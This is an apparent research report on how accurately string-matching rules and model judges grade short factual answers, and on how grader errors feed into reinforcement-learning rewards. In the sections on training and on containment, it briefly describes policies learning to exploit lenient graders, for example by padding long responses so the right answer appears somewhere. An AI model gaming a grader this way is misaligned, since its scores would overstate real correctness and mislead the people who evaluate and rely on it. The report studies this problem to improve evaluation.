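# How reliably language models grade answers, and what lenient grading does to agent training

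## What it means to grade an answer

Grading an answer means deciding whether a reply to a question is right. Researchers who test language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt) may give dozens of models the same test, which can have thousands of questions. They usually leave the grading to another program, which compares each reply with a stored answer to the question. That program makes mistakes, which shift the scores people use to compare models. Developers also train models on such grades, so the mistakes can change what a model learns.

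*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One *question*, for example, asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The *reference answer* stored with it is "Michio Sugeno". The model under test writes a *response*, which may be just the name or a paragraph containing it. A *grader* is any procedure that takes the response and the reference answer and returns a *verdict*. Some graders are string rules, which compare characters or words; others are model judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether the response matches the reference. The simplest verdict is accept or reject, but the model judge used for SimpleQA returns one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted.

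### Strict correctness

Identifying a grader's mistakes requires a standard that doesn't depend on the grader. This report uses *strict correctness*. A response is strictly correct if it commits to one answer and a careful human with the reference answer would accept it as fully right. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a response "commits" and whether it is "fully" right. Two careful people can disagree about this until someone writes down a convention for the awkward cases.

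An answer that leaves out part of the reference should not always be marked incorrect. The SimpleQA grading prompt accepts "San Francisco" where the reference is "San Francisco, California", because the question asked for a city, and it accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, because the surname is easy to presume. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave their human markers guidelines under which "December" is incorrect if the reference is "December 20". The two conventions are compatible if the test is whether the answer gives what the question asked for, since a month doesn't answer a question about a day.

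A scheme with three grades also needs a rule for incomplete answers. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts them as incorrect and reserves "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a factual claim. SimpleQA's prompt splits incomplete answers between the two grades. If a model is asked for the names of Obama's children and says only "Malia", the answer is graded incorrect, but if the model also admits to not knowing the other name, the answer is graded "not attempted". Neither response is strictly correct, so both get the same grade when the only options are correct and not correct.

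Numerical answers need their own version of the rule. The original SimpleQA prompt told the judge to accept a number only if it matched the reference to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, instead includes an accepted range in each numerical reference answer. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and the range is 8,199 to 8,365. The judge marked a response of 8,333 incorrect under the old prompt, but it now passes. Small counts must still match exactly.

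The opposite problem is an answer with extra detail. Thakur and colleagues told their markers to accept "December 20, in Paris" for "December 20", provided the addition is not false and doesn't clash with the rest of the answer. Haas and colleagues likewise have the judge ignore any part of the response that doesn't answer the question, unless it contradicts the reference. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) is stricter. It defines a response as equivalent to the reference only if it has at least as much relevant information and no more irrelevant information, so a correct but padded answer can fail. Accepting harmless detail seems better for judging whether a model knows a fact, since padding is a fault of style.

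Hedging alone doesn't count against a response either. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct under both the original and the revised SimpleQA prompts because it puts forward one answer. The prompts treat responses that offer several candidates differently. One of their example responses proposes Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The original prompt classes this as incorrect, and the revised one classes it as not attempted. The revised prompt lets a response mention several candidates only if it settles on one, which the judge then marks. Haas and colleagues say they wanted to make sure that a model gains nothing by listing guesses in the hope that one is right.

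Some grading prompts may let a response pass when it lists several possible answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to accept a response that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer. A list of five names that includes the right one arguably covers that answer. The list fails under strict correctness because the reader still doesn't know which name to believe.

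A judge's verdicts also vary on the cases these conventions cover. Haas and colleagues had the original judge grade each response ten times with a high randomness setting, then read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. These responses repeatedly included extra information, nearly correct numbers, or soft refusals that hint at an answer without giving one.

### When the reference answer is the problem

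A careful human grading against a reference answer may know something that the reference leaves out. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about Beijing's earlier name. "Jicheng" is a credible answer, but it isn't on the benchmark's list of accepted answers, so graders who keep to the list will reject it even though looking it up would lead them to accept it.

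Published studies use two somewhat different standards, agreement with the reference and factual correctness. The gap between them can be large, so it helps to check which one an error rate is based on. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two people who could not see the references check 400 answers against the facts, then compared the results with labels based on the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually right, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. Incomplete references therefore mostly make a grader look harsher on true answers than its matching alone would suggest.

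Some questions have no settled answer. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two human markers who could use a search engine disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, and a third had to break the ties. Most of the disputed questions were ambiguous, asked for a list, or had answers that changed with time, such as the latest series of a television show. Wei and colleagues wrote the SimpleQA questions to avoid this. Both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are good answers to where Barack and Michelle Obama met, so a question had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. Even so, they estimated that around 3% of SimpleQA questions had a real defect. Human markers can agree closely when the questions are good. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, Thakur and colleagues found that each of three human markers agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time.

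### The two error rates

A grader measured against strict correctness can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. A lenient grader produces many false positives, and a harsh one produces many false negatives.

Each kind of error has a rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- false-positive rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
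- false-negative rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, express the same thing as two conditional probabilities: the chance that a wrong answer is rewarded and the chance that a right answer is not. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same two rates, with different symbols, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. For graders that give partial marks, Feng and colleagues use the average score given to wrong answers and the average shortfall from full marks on right ones. These equal the same two rates when every mark is 0 or 1.

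Dividing false positives by the total number of answers, rather than by the number of wrong ones, gives a figure that mostly reflects how many answers were wrong. If ten of 100 answers are wrong and the grader accepts five of them, that figure is 5%, even though the grader accepted half of the wrong answers.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The figure that studies of graders most often put first is neither of these rates. It is the *agreement rate*, the share of answers on which the grader and a human give the same verdict. Many add Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

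κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The value of pₑ is the share of answers the human accepts times the share the grader accepts, plus the share the human rejects times the share the grader rejects. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two invented sets of 100 answers show what these numbers leave out. The *even set* has 50 right answers, and the *mostly right set* has 90.

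| | Even set | Mostly right set |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 85 |
| Right answers rejected (false negatives) | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 5.6% |

In the even set, the human and the grader each accept half the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the mostly right set, each accepts 90% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44.

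Both graders have a 90% agreement rate, but one accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and the other accepts half. Neither the agreement rate nor the total score is enough to measure leniency. The graders accept 50 and 90 answers, which matches the number that were right in each case, because each grader happens to accept as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones.

The errors stop cancelling when the mix of answers changes. Suppose a weaker model gets only 20 of 100 questions right and each grader keeps the same error rates, though real graders may not. The grader from the even set would accept about 26 answers, while the grader from the mostly right set would accept about 59, nearly three times the number that are right.

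Real comparisons can mislead in the same way. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared how well two judges detected rule-breaking responses, which made up 8.3% of a labelled set of 1,000. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 43% of the violations, while the one with 85% accuracy missed 24% but raised more false alarms. Thakur and colleagues found model judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the one humans gave it.

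Kappa does better than the agreement rate here because it drops from 0.80 to 0.44, which gives some warning. But it is awkward to use for this job, partly because it doesn't show whether a grader is lenient or harsh. If the mostly right set is reversed, so that 90 answers are wrong and ten are right, and the grader rejects 85 of the wrong answers and accepts five of the right ones, kappa is again 0.44. This grader is harsh, since it rejects half the right answers and accepts fewer than 6% of the wrong ones.

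Kappa also changes with the mix of right and wrong answers, even if the grader stays the same. If the grader from the even set, with its 10% error rates, marks 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, agreement stays at 90%, but kappa falls from 0.80 to about 0.59 only because right answers are now more common. Statisticians have long known of this effect, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes as a paradox that appears when one outcome is very frequent. Collot and colleagues go further and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known, because the aim is then to measure accuracy rather than consistency between two markers.

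Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with a closely related statistic, Scott's pi. They objected that kappa calculates chance agreement from each marker's own acceptance rate, which partly hides any difference in generosity between the markers, and that difference is part of what one wants to measure. In the invented sets the two statistics are equal because the human and the grader accept the same number of answers. Either statistic is a reasonable summary of how closely two markers agree, but finding out whether a grader is lenient requires counting how many of the wrong answers it accepted.

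### How training uses the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, makes several complete attempts at the same question. Each attempt is a *rollout*, which for a system that can search the web includes the searches as well as the final answer. The grader scores every rollout, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the behaviour in higher-scored rollouts more likely and the behaviour in lower-scored ones less likely. In the common set-up that Gupta and Joshi describe, the score is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it, and the algorithm compares each rollout with the others for the same question. These small adjustments add up over many questions and rounds. The algorithm has no information about correctness except the grader's scores, so when the grader accepts a wrong answer, the policy becomes more likely to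 produce answers of that kind, just as it would if the answer were right.

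## String rules and how far containment over-credits

String rules are the graders that use the least compute. They need no second model and always return the same verdict on the same text, so developers can run them on every rollout with almost no added compute. But they compare spellings, while strict correctness depends on what a response claims. Containment, which accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, can be very lenient on long responses but is often slightly harsh on short ones.

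### The four rules

Every string rule begins with *normalisation*, which removes differences that don't affect meaning. A common method converts letters to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and replaces repeated spaces with a single space. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained language models to use a search engine while answering questions. One of their test questions asks who was US president in the year Citibank was founded. The reference answer is "james madison", so a grader that skipped normalisation would reject the response "James Madison".

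After normalisation, suppose the reference has R words, the response has S words, and they share C words. The four rules are then:

- exact match = 1 if the response equals the reference, otherwise 0
- containment = 1 if the reference appears in the response as an unbroken run of words, otherwise 0
- token recall = C / R
- token F1 = 2C / (S + R)

A "token" here is a word. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of token recall and *precision*, the share of the response's words that are in the reference, which is C / S. The harmonic mean of p and q is 2pq / (p + q), and putting in C / S and C / R gives the formula above. When a question has several reference answers, graders usually score the response against each one and keep the highest score. Some papers call containment "cover exact match" or "substring match".

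The table applies the rules to four responses to the question "Who painted *Nighthawks*?", with the reference answer "Edward Hopper".

| Response | Strictly correct? | Exact match | Containment | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Hopper | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hopper | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Edward Hopper, Norman Rockwell or Grant Wood | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |

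The third response has five words and shares two with the reference, so its token F1 is 4 / (5 + 2), or 0.57. The fourth also shares two but has seven words, so its F1 is 4 / (7 + 2), or 0.44. "Hopper" is strictly correct because the surname is enough to identify the painter, much as "Michelle" was in the SimpleQA example.

Containment gives the wrong verdict on three of these four responses, and exact match on only one. Exact match does well here partly because both correct responses are bare names. If a model writes "Nighthawks is by Edward Hopper", exact match rejects it and containment accepts it. No pass mark on token F1 can separate that sentence from "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". Both score 0.57, because each has five words and two of them match the correct answer.

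Exact match, containment and token recall run from strictest to loosest. A response that passes exact match also passes containment, and a response that passes containment (on whole words) has a token recall of 1. Switching from exact match to containment therefore can't lower a system's score. It removes some false negatives and adds some false positives, but the score alone doesn't show how many of each. Token recall is looser still because the reference's words can appear anywhere in the response, so "Edward Burne-Jones or Dennis Hopper" gets full marks when the reference is "Edward Hopper". Token F1 has no fixed place in this order.

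### Variants of containment

Some graders apply containment in both directions, accepting a response if it contains the reference or if the reference contains it. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of training methods, scored four sets of factual questions this way. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how models react when a user challenges their answers, used a whole-word version.

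The two-way rule correctly accepts "Hopper", as well as "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California". But it also accepts "December" for "December 20", even if the question asked for a day. An empty response would pass as well, since every string contains the empty string. Fan and colleagues avoid this by giving empty responses and explicit refusals a score of zero.

Another variant compares the response with stored wrong answers as well as right ones. Fan and colleagues used it for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Their rule computes a word-overlap F1 between the response and every stored answer, and accepts the response only if its best score against a right answer is strictly higher than its best score against a wrong one. If "Norman Rockwell" were a stored wrong answer to the *Nighthawks* question, "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper"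 would score 0.57 against both painters and fail because of the tie. But "Edward Hopper, not Norman Rockwell" would also tie and fail, because counting shared words can't show which painter the response endorses.

### How containment accepts wrong answers

The Rockwell response is Tran's example of a rejected mention, where a response names the reference answer but dismisses it. Rejected mentions are probably rare when a model answers a question without added context, but they become common once the prompt contains the reference answer.

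Tran asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, 500 trivia questions and kept the 139 that it got wrong both at first and when asked to answer again. Tran then gave the model the correct answer in a further message. Containment marked 72% of the replies correct when the message simply stated the answer, and 71% when it presented the answer as a retrieved note. A language model that read the full replies accepted only 55% and 25%, respectively. Mistral tends to restate a supplied answer inside a longer sentence, sometimes to disagree with it, and containment counts even those replies as corrections. In a separate set of 200 questions, the user's message challenged the model and named the right answer. Containment counted 49 answers as corrected, but only 39 remained after Tran removed those that a language model judged not to endorse the right answer.

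Containment also over-credits lists of candidates, because it has no penalty for length. A response that lists dozens of painters passes if one of them is correct. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) generated 510 questions from an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and the relations between them, and had ten models answer with an extract from the catalogue in the prompt. The matching rule was slightly looser than containment, crediting any response that contained the name of a target concept or at least 80% of the longer words in that name. O'Hare then scored the extract itself as though it were the answer. It got 96.4%, while the ten models scored between 89.7% and 94.2%, so pasting the whole prompt back would have beaten every model.

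Short reference answers can match wrong responses by accident, even in ordinary prose. If the question is "Are both films French?" and the reference is "no", the response "There is no doubt that both films are French" passes because it contains the word "no". Digits are more prone to this under a plain character search, which finds the reference "4" inside "1942". Matching whole words prevents that error, but a response that mentions a 4 for some other reason will still pass.

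Comparison questions have a related problem because they already contain the reference answer, so almost any full-sentence reply would repeat it and pass. For example, a model asked whether Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell was born first might repeat both names and then pick Rockwell. Containment would mark this correct because the response includes the reference answer, "Edward Hopper".

O'Hare found a version of this in the ontology questions. In 9,865 cases, the extract showed a target name and the rule credited a response with it. In 208 of those cases, the name was also part of the name of the question's subject, so a model could earn the credit by restating the question. O'Hare had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judge a sample of credited cases. The sample included seven of the 208, and GPT-4.1 judged that only four of the seven asserted the relation the question asked about.

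### How containment rejects right answers

Kamalloo and colleagues categorized the correct answers that exact match rejects. More than half were semantically equivalent to the reference, such as another name for the same person or a more elaborate phrasing. Others differed in number format or in the level of detail of a date or place, or reflected another valid reading of an ambiguous question. Containment accepts many of the elaborate phrasings because they often still contain the reference, but it accepts few of the other answers.

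Aliases are the simplest case. "Bombay" doesn't contain "Mumbai", so a grader needs both names on its list. TriviaQA stores a list of aliases with each question, but somebody has to think of every alias in advance. Transliteration adds to the work because a single Russian or Arabic name can have several accepted English spellings.

Correct dates and numbers can fail string rules when their format differs from the reference. One question in Song and colleagues' tests has the reference "20 June 1837". The response "June 20, 1837" has the same three words in a different order, so it fails containment, though its token recall and token F1 are both 1. "1,200" and "twelve hundred" have no words in common, so no string rule will match them unless normalisation converts numbers.

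Spacing can matter too. Seven of O'Hare's target names run their words together, such as "SustainabilityReporting". On one question, nine of the ten models wrote "Sustainability Reporting" and got no credit. Spacing lost the models credit in only ten of 11,360 cases, because they usually copied the run-together form from the extract they were given. A model without the extract would have had less reason to leave out the space.

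Reference answers taken from a document also cause false negatives. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, tested whether training could teach a model the contents of documents. They adapted questions from a reading-comprehension dataset whose reference answers are stretches of text from a passage, and had the trained models answer without seeing the passage. Containment is a hard test in this setting because a model that has learned a fact may well put it in its own words, while a reader with the passage open can copy the exact phrase. The longer the reference answer, the more likely a right answer is to differ from it somewhere.

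Some false negatives come from output formatting rather than language. In Tran's runs, Llama-3-8B ran past the end of its reply, adding a stray formatting label and repeating the answer. Containment missed answers that had no space between them and the label. Cutting the text at the label changed the verdict on 9% to 19% of Llama's second replies. Tran also dropped the PopQA dataset because failures in the matching and output format gave several models scores of zero.

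### How large the gaps are

In their main benchmark comparison, Song and colleagues scored 30 combinations of model and method both by containment and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Containment gave much higher scores than the judge for some combinations and much lower scores for others. The questions are "multi-hop", meaning that an answer depends on combining two or more facts. The rows below are a selection, with scores in per cent.

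| Method and answering model | Dataset | Containment | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT, GPT-4o-mini | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2 | 11.4 | +37.8 |
| IRCoT, GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 43.4 | 30.8 | +12.6 |
| Standard retrieval, Marco-o1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 44.2 | 18.4 | +25.8 |
| Standard retrieval, GPT-4o-mini | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.4 | 29.2 | +5.2 |
| Standard retrieval, GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 34.2 | 45.0 | −10.8 |
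| Self-Ask, GPT-4o-mini | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.6 | 47.8 | −14.2 |

IRCoT alternates between retrieving documents and writing a reasoning step. Standard retrieval fetches documents once, and then the model answers. Self-Ask has the model ask itself smaller questions before answering. Marco-o1 is a model trained to reason at length.

These scores are totals, so they don't show how the two graders marked each answer, but they do set a minimum on how often the graders disagreed. The containment score minus the judge score equals the share of answers that only containment accepted minus the share that only the judge accepted. For IRCoT on 2WikiMultiHopQA, that difference is 37.8 points. The share that only the judge accepted can't be negative, so at least 37.8% of all answers passed containment and failed the judge. That is more than three quarters of the answers that containment accepted. By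 the same argument, at least 10.8% of the standard-retrieval answers on HotpotQA passed the judge and failed containment.

Two graders can give similar overall scores and still disagree on many answers, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. When GPT-4o-mini answered the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions without retrieval, it scored 34.8% by containment and 34.6% by the judge, but the two may still have disagreed on many of its answers.

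The choice of grader also changes which method looks best. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, IRCoT ranks third by containment but last by the judge among the 13 methods tested with GPT-4o-mini. Self-Ask rises from eighth by containment to joint second by the judge.

This doesn't show that the judge was right. Its instructions were to accept an answer only if it "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the reference. GPT-4o-mini could have applied that strictly and rejected long chains of reasoning that did reach the right answer. It could also have accepted near misses in the HotpotQA answers. The 37.8-point gap is the minimum rate at which the two graders disagreed, and an unknown share of it is judge error. I still think judge error is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap, because a page of reasoning about two films can easily mention the right one.

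Fan and colleagues found much smaller gaps. They tested the original Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and two versions with further training, one using an existing method called FSPO and the other using their own method, CorVer. They scored each version's answers to 35,821 questions from three datasets with both two-way containment and the one-way rule. They also had a model judge from the GLM family grade the answers to a sample of 300 questions. Scores are percentages.

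| Version | Two-way, all questions | One-way, all questions | Two-way, 300 questions | Model judge, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.68 | 36.20 | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| FSPO | 40.60 | 39.36 | 47.00 | 47.33 |
| CorVer | 45.98 | 45.67 | 52.33 | 54.33 |

Dropping the reverse match lowered the original model's score by about 1.5 points and CorVer's by only 0.3, and widened CorVer's lead over FSPO from 5.38 points to 6.31. The original model had 457 answers that passed only because the reference contained them, and CorVer had 132. Some of these answers will have been like "Hopper" and others like "December", but the rescoring doesn't separate the two kinds.

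On the 300 questions, even two-way containment accepted fewer answers than the judge for all three versions, by six, one and six. The sample is small and errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but these net differences show no sign of leniency. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues graded only the final answer, which the model had to write separately from its reasoning, so names mentioned only in the reasoning earned no credit.

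In Tran's study, neither grader was clearly better. Tran had *preregistered* the scoring, fixing the method in writing before generating any answers, and had planned to grade everything with a model judge as well. The judge missed the accuracy bar set in the plan, so two-way containment stayed the main grader despite its known flaw. Two people later labelled 300 answers without seeing the verdicts. They agreed on 253 of the 272 that both considered clear, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. That figure measures how well the two people agreed with each other and does not measure how well containment agreed with either of them.

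One of Tran's results depended on the grader. The plan set a 15% threshold for the share of persistent errors a model could correct without the user supplying an answer. After one message that supplied no answer, Llama-3-8B corrected 15 of 160 errors, or 9.4%, when graded by containment. When the judge graded the answers instead, and a second model reviewed the cases where the judge and containment disagreed, the count was 24, exactly 15%. Under these new labels, however, nine of the 24 answers had been right from the start and were in the error set only because containment had wrongly rejected them. After Tran redefined the set with the new labels, the rate was 15 of 149, or 10.1%.

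O'Hare's audit of the ontology answers found that the matching rule gave slightly too much credit. The rule credited 93.1% of the target names that appeared in the extract. GPT-4.1 reviewed 240 of the credited cases and upheld 233. It also reviewed 120 cases that the rule had rejected and found three right answers. Weighting the two samples by the size of the groups they came from gives a corrected rate of 90.5%, about 2.5 points lower. No human checked GPT-4.1's verdicts.

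The overstatement was only 2.5 points because nearly all the answers were right, which left few chances to accept a wrong one. Scaling up O'Hare's samples gives roughly 1,000 cases in which the response didn't assert the relation, and the rule credited about 290 of them. Its false-positive rate was therefore nearly 30%, while its false-negative rate was well under 1%. The false-positive estimate is rough because it rests on seven rejected credits.

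### When containment is lenient and when it is strict

The length of the response probably matters most. Song and colleagues' own trained model had to put only a short final answer in its answer field, and its training reward was token F1, which falls with every unnecessary word. They report four scores for the version built on Qwen-2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Dataset | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | Model judge |
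|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.0 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Bamboogle | 45.6 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 |

Containment scores 1.4 to 9.6 points below the judge on all three datasets, whereas for IRCoT the same rule scored 37.8 points above the same judge. A short answer has little room to mention the correct answer and reject it, or to list extra candidates, so the remaining disagreements are mostly aliases and alternative phrasings that containment misses.

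Whether containment scores higher than the judge also depends on the questions. In Song and colleagues' comparison, which has the same 30 rows of methods and models for both datasets, the judge's score is higher in 26 rows on HotpotQA, while containment's is higher in 23 rows on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This could be because 2WikiMultiHopQA includes yes-or-no questions and comparison questions that name the candidate answers, though Song and colleagues didn't test this.

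How far containment over-credits also depends on whether the prompt contains the reference answer. Tran gave Mistral one sentence of evidence for each question it kept getting wrong. When the sentence included the correct answer, containment accepted 76% of the replies and the model reader 63%. When the sentence lacked the answer, containment accepted 2% and the model reader 6%. So containment was too generous when the model could repeat the answer from the prompt and, if the model reader was right, slightly too harsh when it couldn't. Systems that search the web are usually in the first situation, because a successful search puts the answer in the prompt.

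An accepted answer is also less trustworthy when the questions are hard, because more of the answers are wrong to begin with. When the models had the extract and it showed the target name, O'Hare's judge upheld 97% of the sampled credits. For names that the extract didn't show, O'Hare also checked the answers the models gave without any extract. The rule credited 92 of these 760 answers, and the judge upheld only 71 of the 92, or 77%.

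Containment therefore grades short final answers reasonably well when the alias lists are good. Its errors there tend to be small, and they tend to mark correct answers wrong. It works poorly for free-running text, for yes-or-no and comparison questions, and for models that have the answer in their prompt. Response length can also change during training. When Song and colleagues tried containment as a reward, the model often wrote long responses with the right answer somewhere among irrelevant material.

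## How a model judge reaches its verdict

A model judge can accept "Bombay" for "Mumbai" without a list of aliases because it compares what the two answers mean. Its developers still have to choose which text it reads, how the prompt defines a match and how its output becomes a score. Those choices can make the same model lenient or harsh.

### What the judge reads

The most restrictive option is to give the judge only a short answer taken from the response. *Cortex* does this, so a name that appears only in the model's reasoning earns no credit. But the judge then never receives a right answer that the model put in the wrong place.

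*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for systems that search the web, has the judge extract the one exact final answer from a response, or write "None" if there isn't one, and compare the result with the reference answer. A response that just lists three painters should therefore fail. But the judge's prompt also contains the reference answer, so a judge could pick the matching name from the list and treat it as the final answer.

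Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, trained small models to answer questions about images by searching the web. Their judge, a version of GPT-4o, reads the whole final report and doesn't have to write out an extracted answer. This is the most lenient arrangement, because every claim in a long report is another chance to match the reference answer.

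Most prompts also include the question. This should help somewhat, because whether "December" is a sufficient answer depends on what was asked. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps, using 330 answers to questions about companies' climate reports. Both people and models graded the answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the same grade as the human on 165 answers without the question and 179 with it.

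### How the prompt defines a match

The prompt that Song and colleagues used for R1-Searcher requires full alignment with the reference's meaning and key information, but it doesn't define "key". The judge therefore has to decide whether to accept "Hopper" when the reference is "Edward Hopper". The requirement encourages strict grading, but how strict the judge is depends on the model.

*TruthRL* (2025), a study of training models to be truthful, gives its judge more detailed rules. The judge gives 1 to an exact match and is told that any other answer will probably get 0. The exceptions are concise, correct summaries of the reference and numbers that match it almost exactly. Answers that contradict themselves or miss the question get 0, and if the reference is a set of items, the answer must contain exactly the same ones. A judge that follows these rules literally will accept few wrong answers,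 but it may reject correct answers that contain harmless extra text.

In their October 2026 prompt, Li and colleagues describe the judge as "high-recall". Recall is the share of right answers that a grader accepts, so the aim is to avoid rejecting right answers. The judge must accept any report that contains the correct answer "anywhere in its content", including as an alias or in another date or number format. It must return "no" if the answer is absent or the report contradicts it.

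This is containment by meaning. The table compares it with ordinary containment and the other two prompts on the *Nighthawks* question. The three prompt columns show the verdicts that each prompt's wording seems to require, but a real judge may give different ones.

| Response | Containment | Full alignment | Strict binary | High-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Reject | Accept | Unclear | Accept |
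| Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Edward Hopper, Norman Rockwell or Grant Wood | Accept | Reject | Reject | Probably accept |

The high-recall prompt fixes most of the string rule's errors. A judge using it can match "June 20, 1837" to "20 June 1837" and shouldn't mistake "no doubt" for the answer "no". The prompt's rule on contradictions should also catch reports that mention the correct answer but reject it, and reports that discuss both painters and then choose the wrong one.

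The judge's prompt has no rule for reports that list several candidate answers. One step tells the judge to locate "the answer expressed by the report", which a strict reader could take to exclude a list. The rest of the prompt favours accepting one, since a list that includes Hopper contains the correct answer. The prompt doesn't penalise length either, so a report that pasted in all its search results could pass whenever one of them stated the answer. It also doesn't specify how to grade a report that names Hopper in its first paragraph and Rockwell in its last, which both contains the right answer and contradicts it.

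The judge prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026), a study of assistants that store facts from earlier conversations, is looser still. The paper describes the judge as lenient about date formats and wordy answers, but the prompt goes much further, with instructions to "be generous" and accept any answer that touches on the same topic or date as the reference. If the reference is 7 May, a reply that puts the same event on 9 May arguably touches on the same topic, so the judge could accept it.

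The prompts also differ in how they treat extra claims. *Cortex* marks an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim. *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives its judge the example "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as an incorrect answer to a question about Barack Obama's children. *ContextBudget* (2026), a study of search agents with limited working memory, allows extra detail as long as it is correct. But its judge receives only the question, the response and the reference, so it has to check the extra detail from its own knowledge.

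### Cutting three grades to two

Mankour and colleagues used three grades so that an answer with only part of the required information could get partial credit. Their main judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its grades compare with the human grades as follows.

| Human grade | Judge: incorrect | Judge: incomplete | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Incomplete | 25 | 24 | 14 |
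| Correct | 18 | 36 | 120 |

Claude and the human chose the same one of the three grades on 227 of 330 answers, a reported "hard match" of about 69%. Treating correct and incomplete as one grade raises the count to 277, a "soft match" of about 84%. Merging the grades also hides differences between judges. Llama 3.1 8B, when given the question, had a soft match on 280 answers, slightly more than Claude, but a hard match on only 179.

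Neither figure shows how lenient the judge is. That depends on what happens to "incomplete" when someone needs a single score. If the human grade "correct" stands for strict correctness, 174 answers were right and 156 were wrong. The judge's grades then give two very different graders:

| Judge grades that count as accepted | Answers accepted | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
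| Correct only | 138 (41.8%) | 18 of 156 (11.5%) | 54 of 174 (31.0%) |
| Correct and incomplete | 204 (61.8%) | 48 of 156 (30.8%) | 18 of 174 (10.3%) |

The true score is 52.7%. With the same grades, the judge understates it by 11 points under the strict cut-off and overstates it by nine under the lenient one. Mankour and colleagues use the strict cut-off when they call the judge conservative. Their error rates, 5.45% for wrong answers accepted and 16.36% for right answers rejected, are lower than those in the table because the denominator is all 330 answers.

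Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, also found that most disagreements between a model judge and a person were over the top two grades. They study assistants that must keep track of changing facts, such as a user's address, and use Llama 3.3 70B to grade the answers. A person graded 100 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or which system had produced each answer. The person's and the judge's grades matched on 80 answers when there were three grades (kappa 0.699) and on 93 when "correct" and "partially correct" both counted as acceptable (kappa 0.847).

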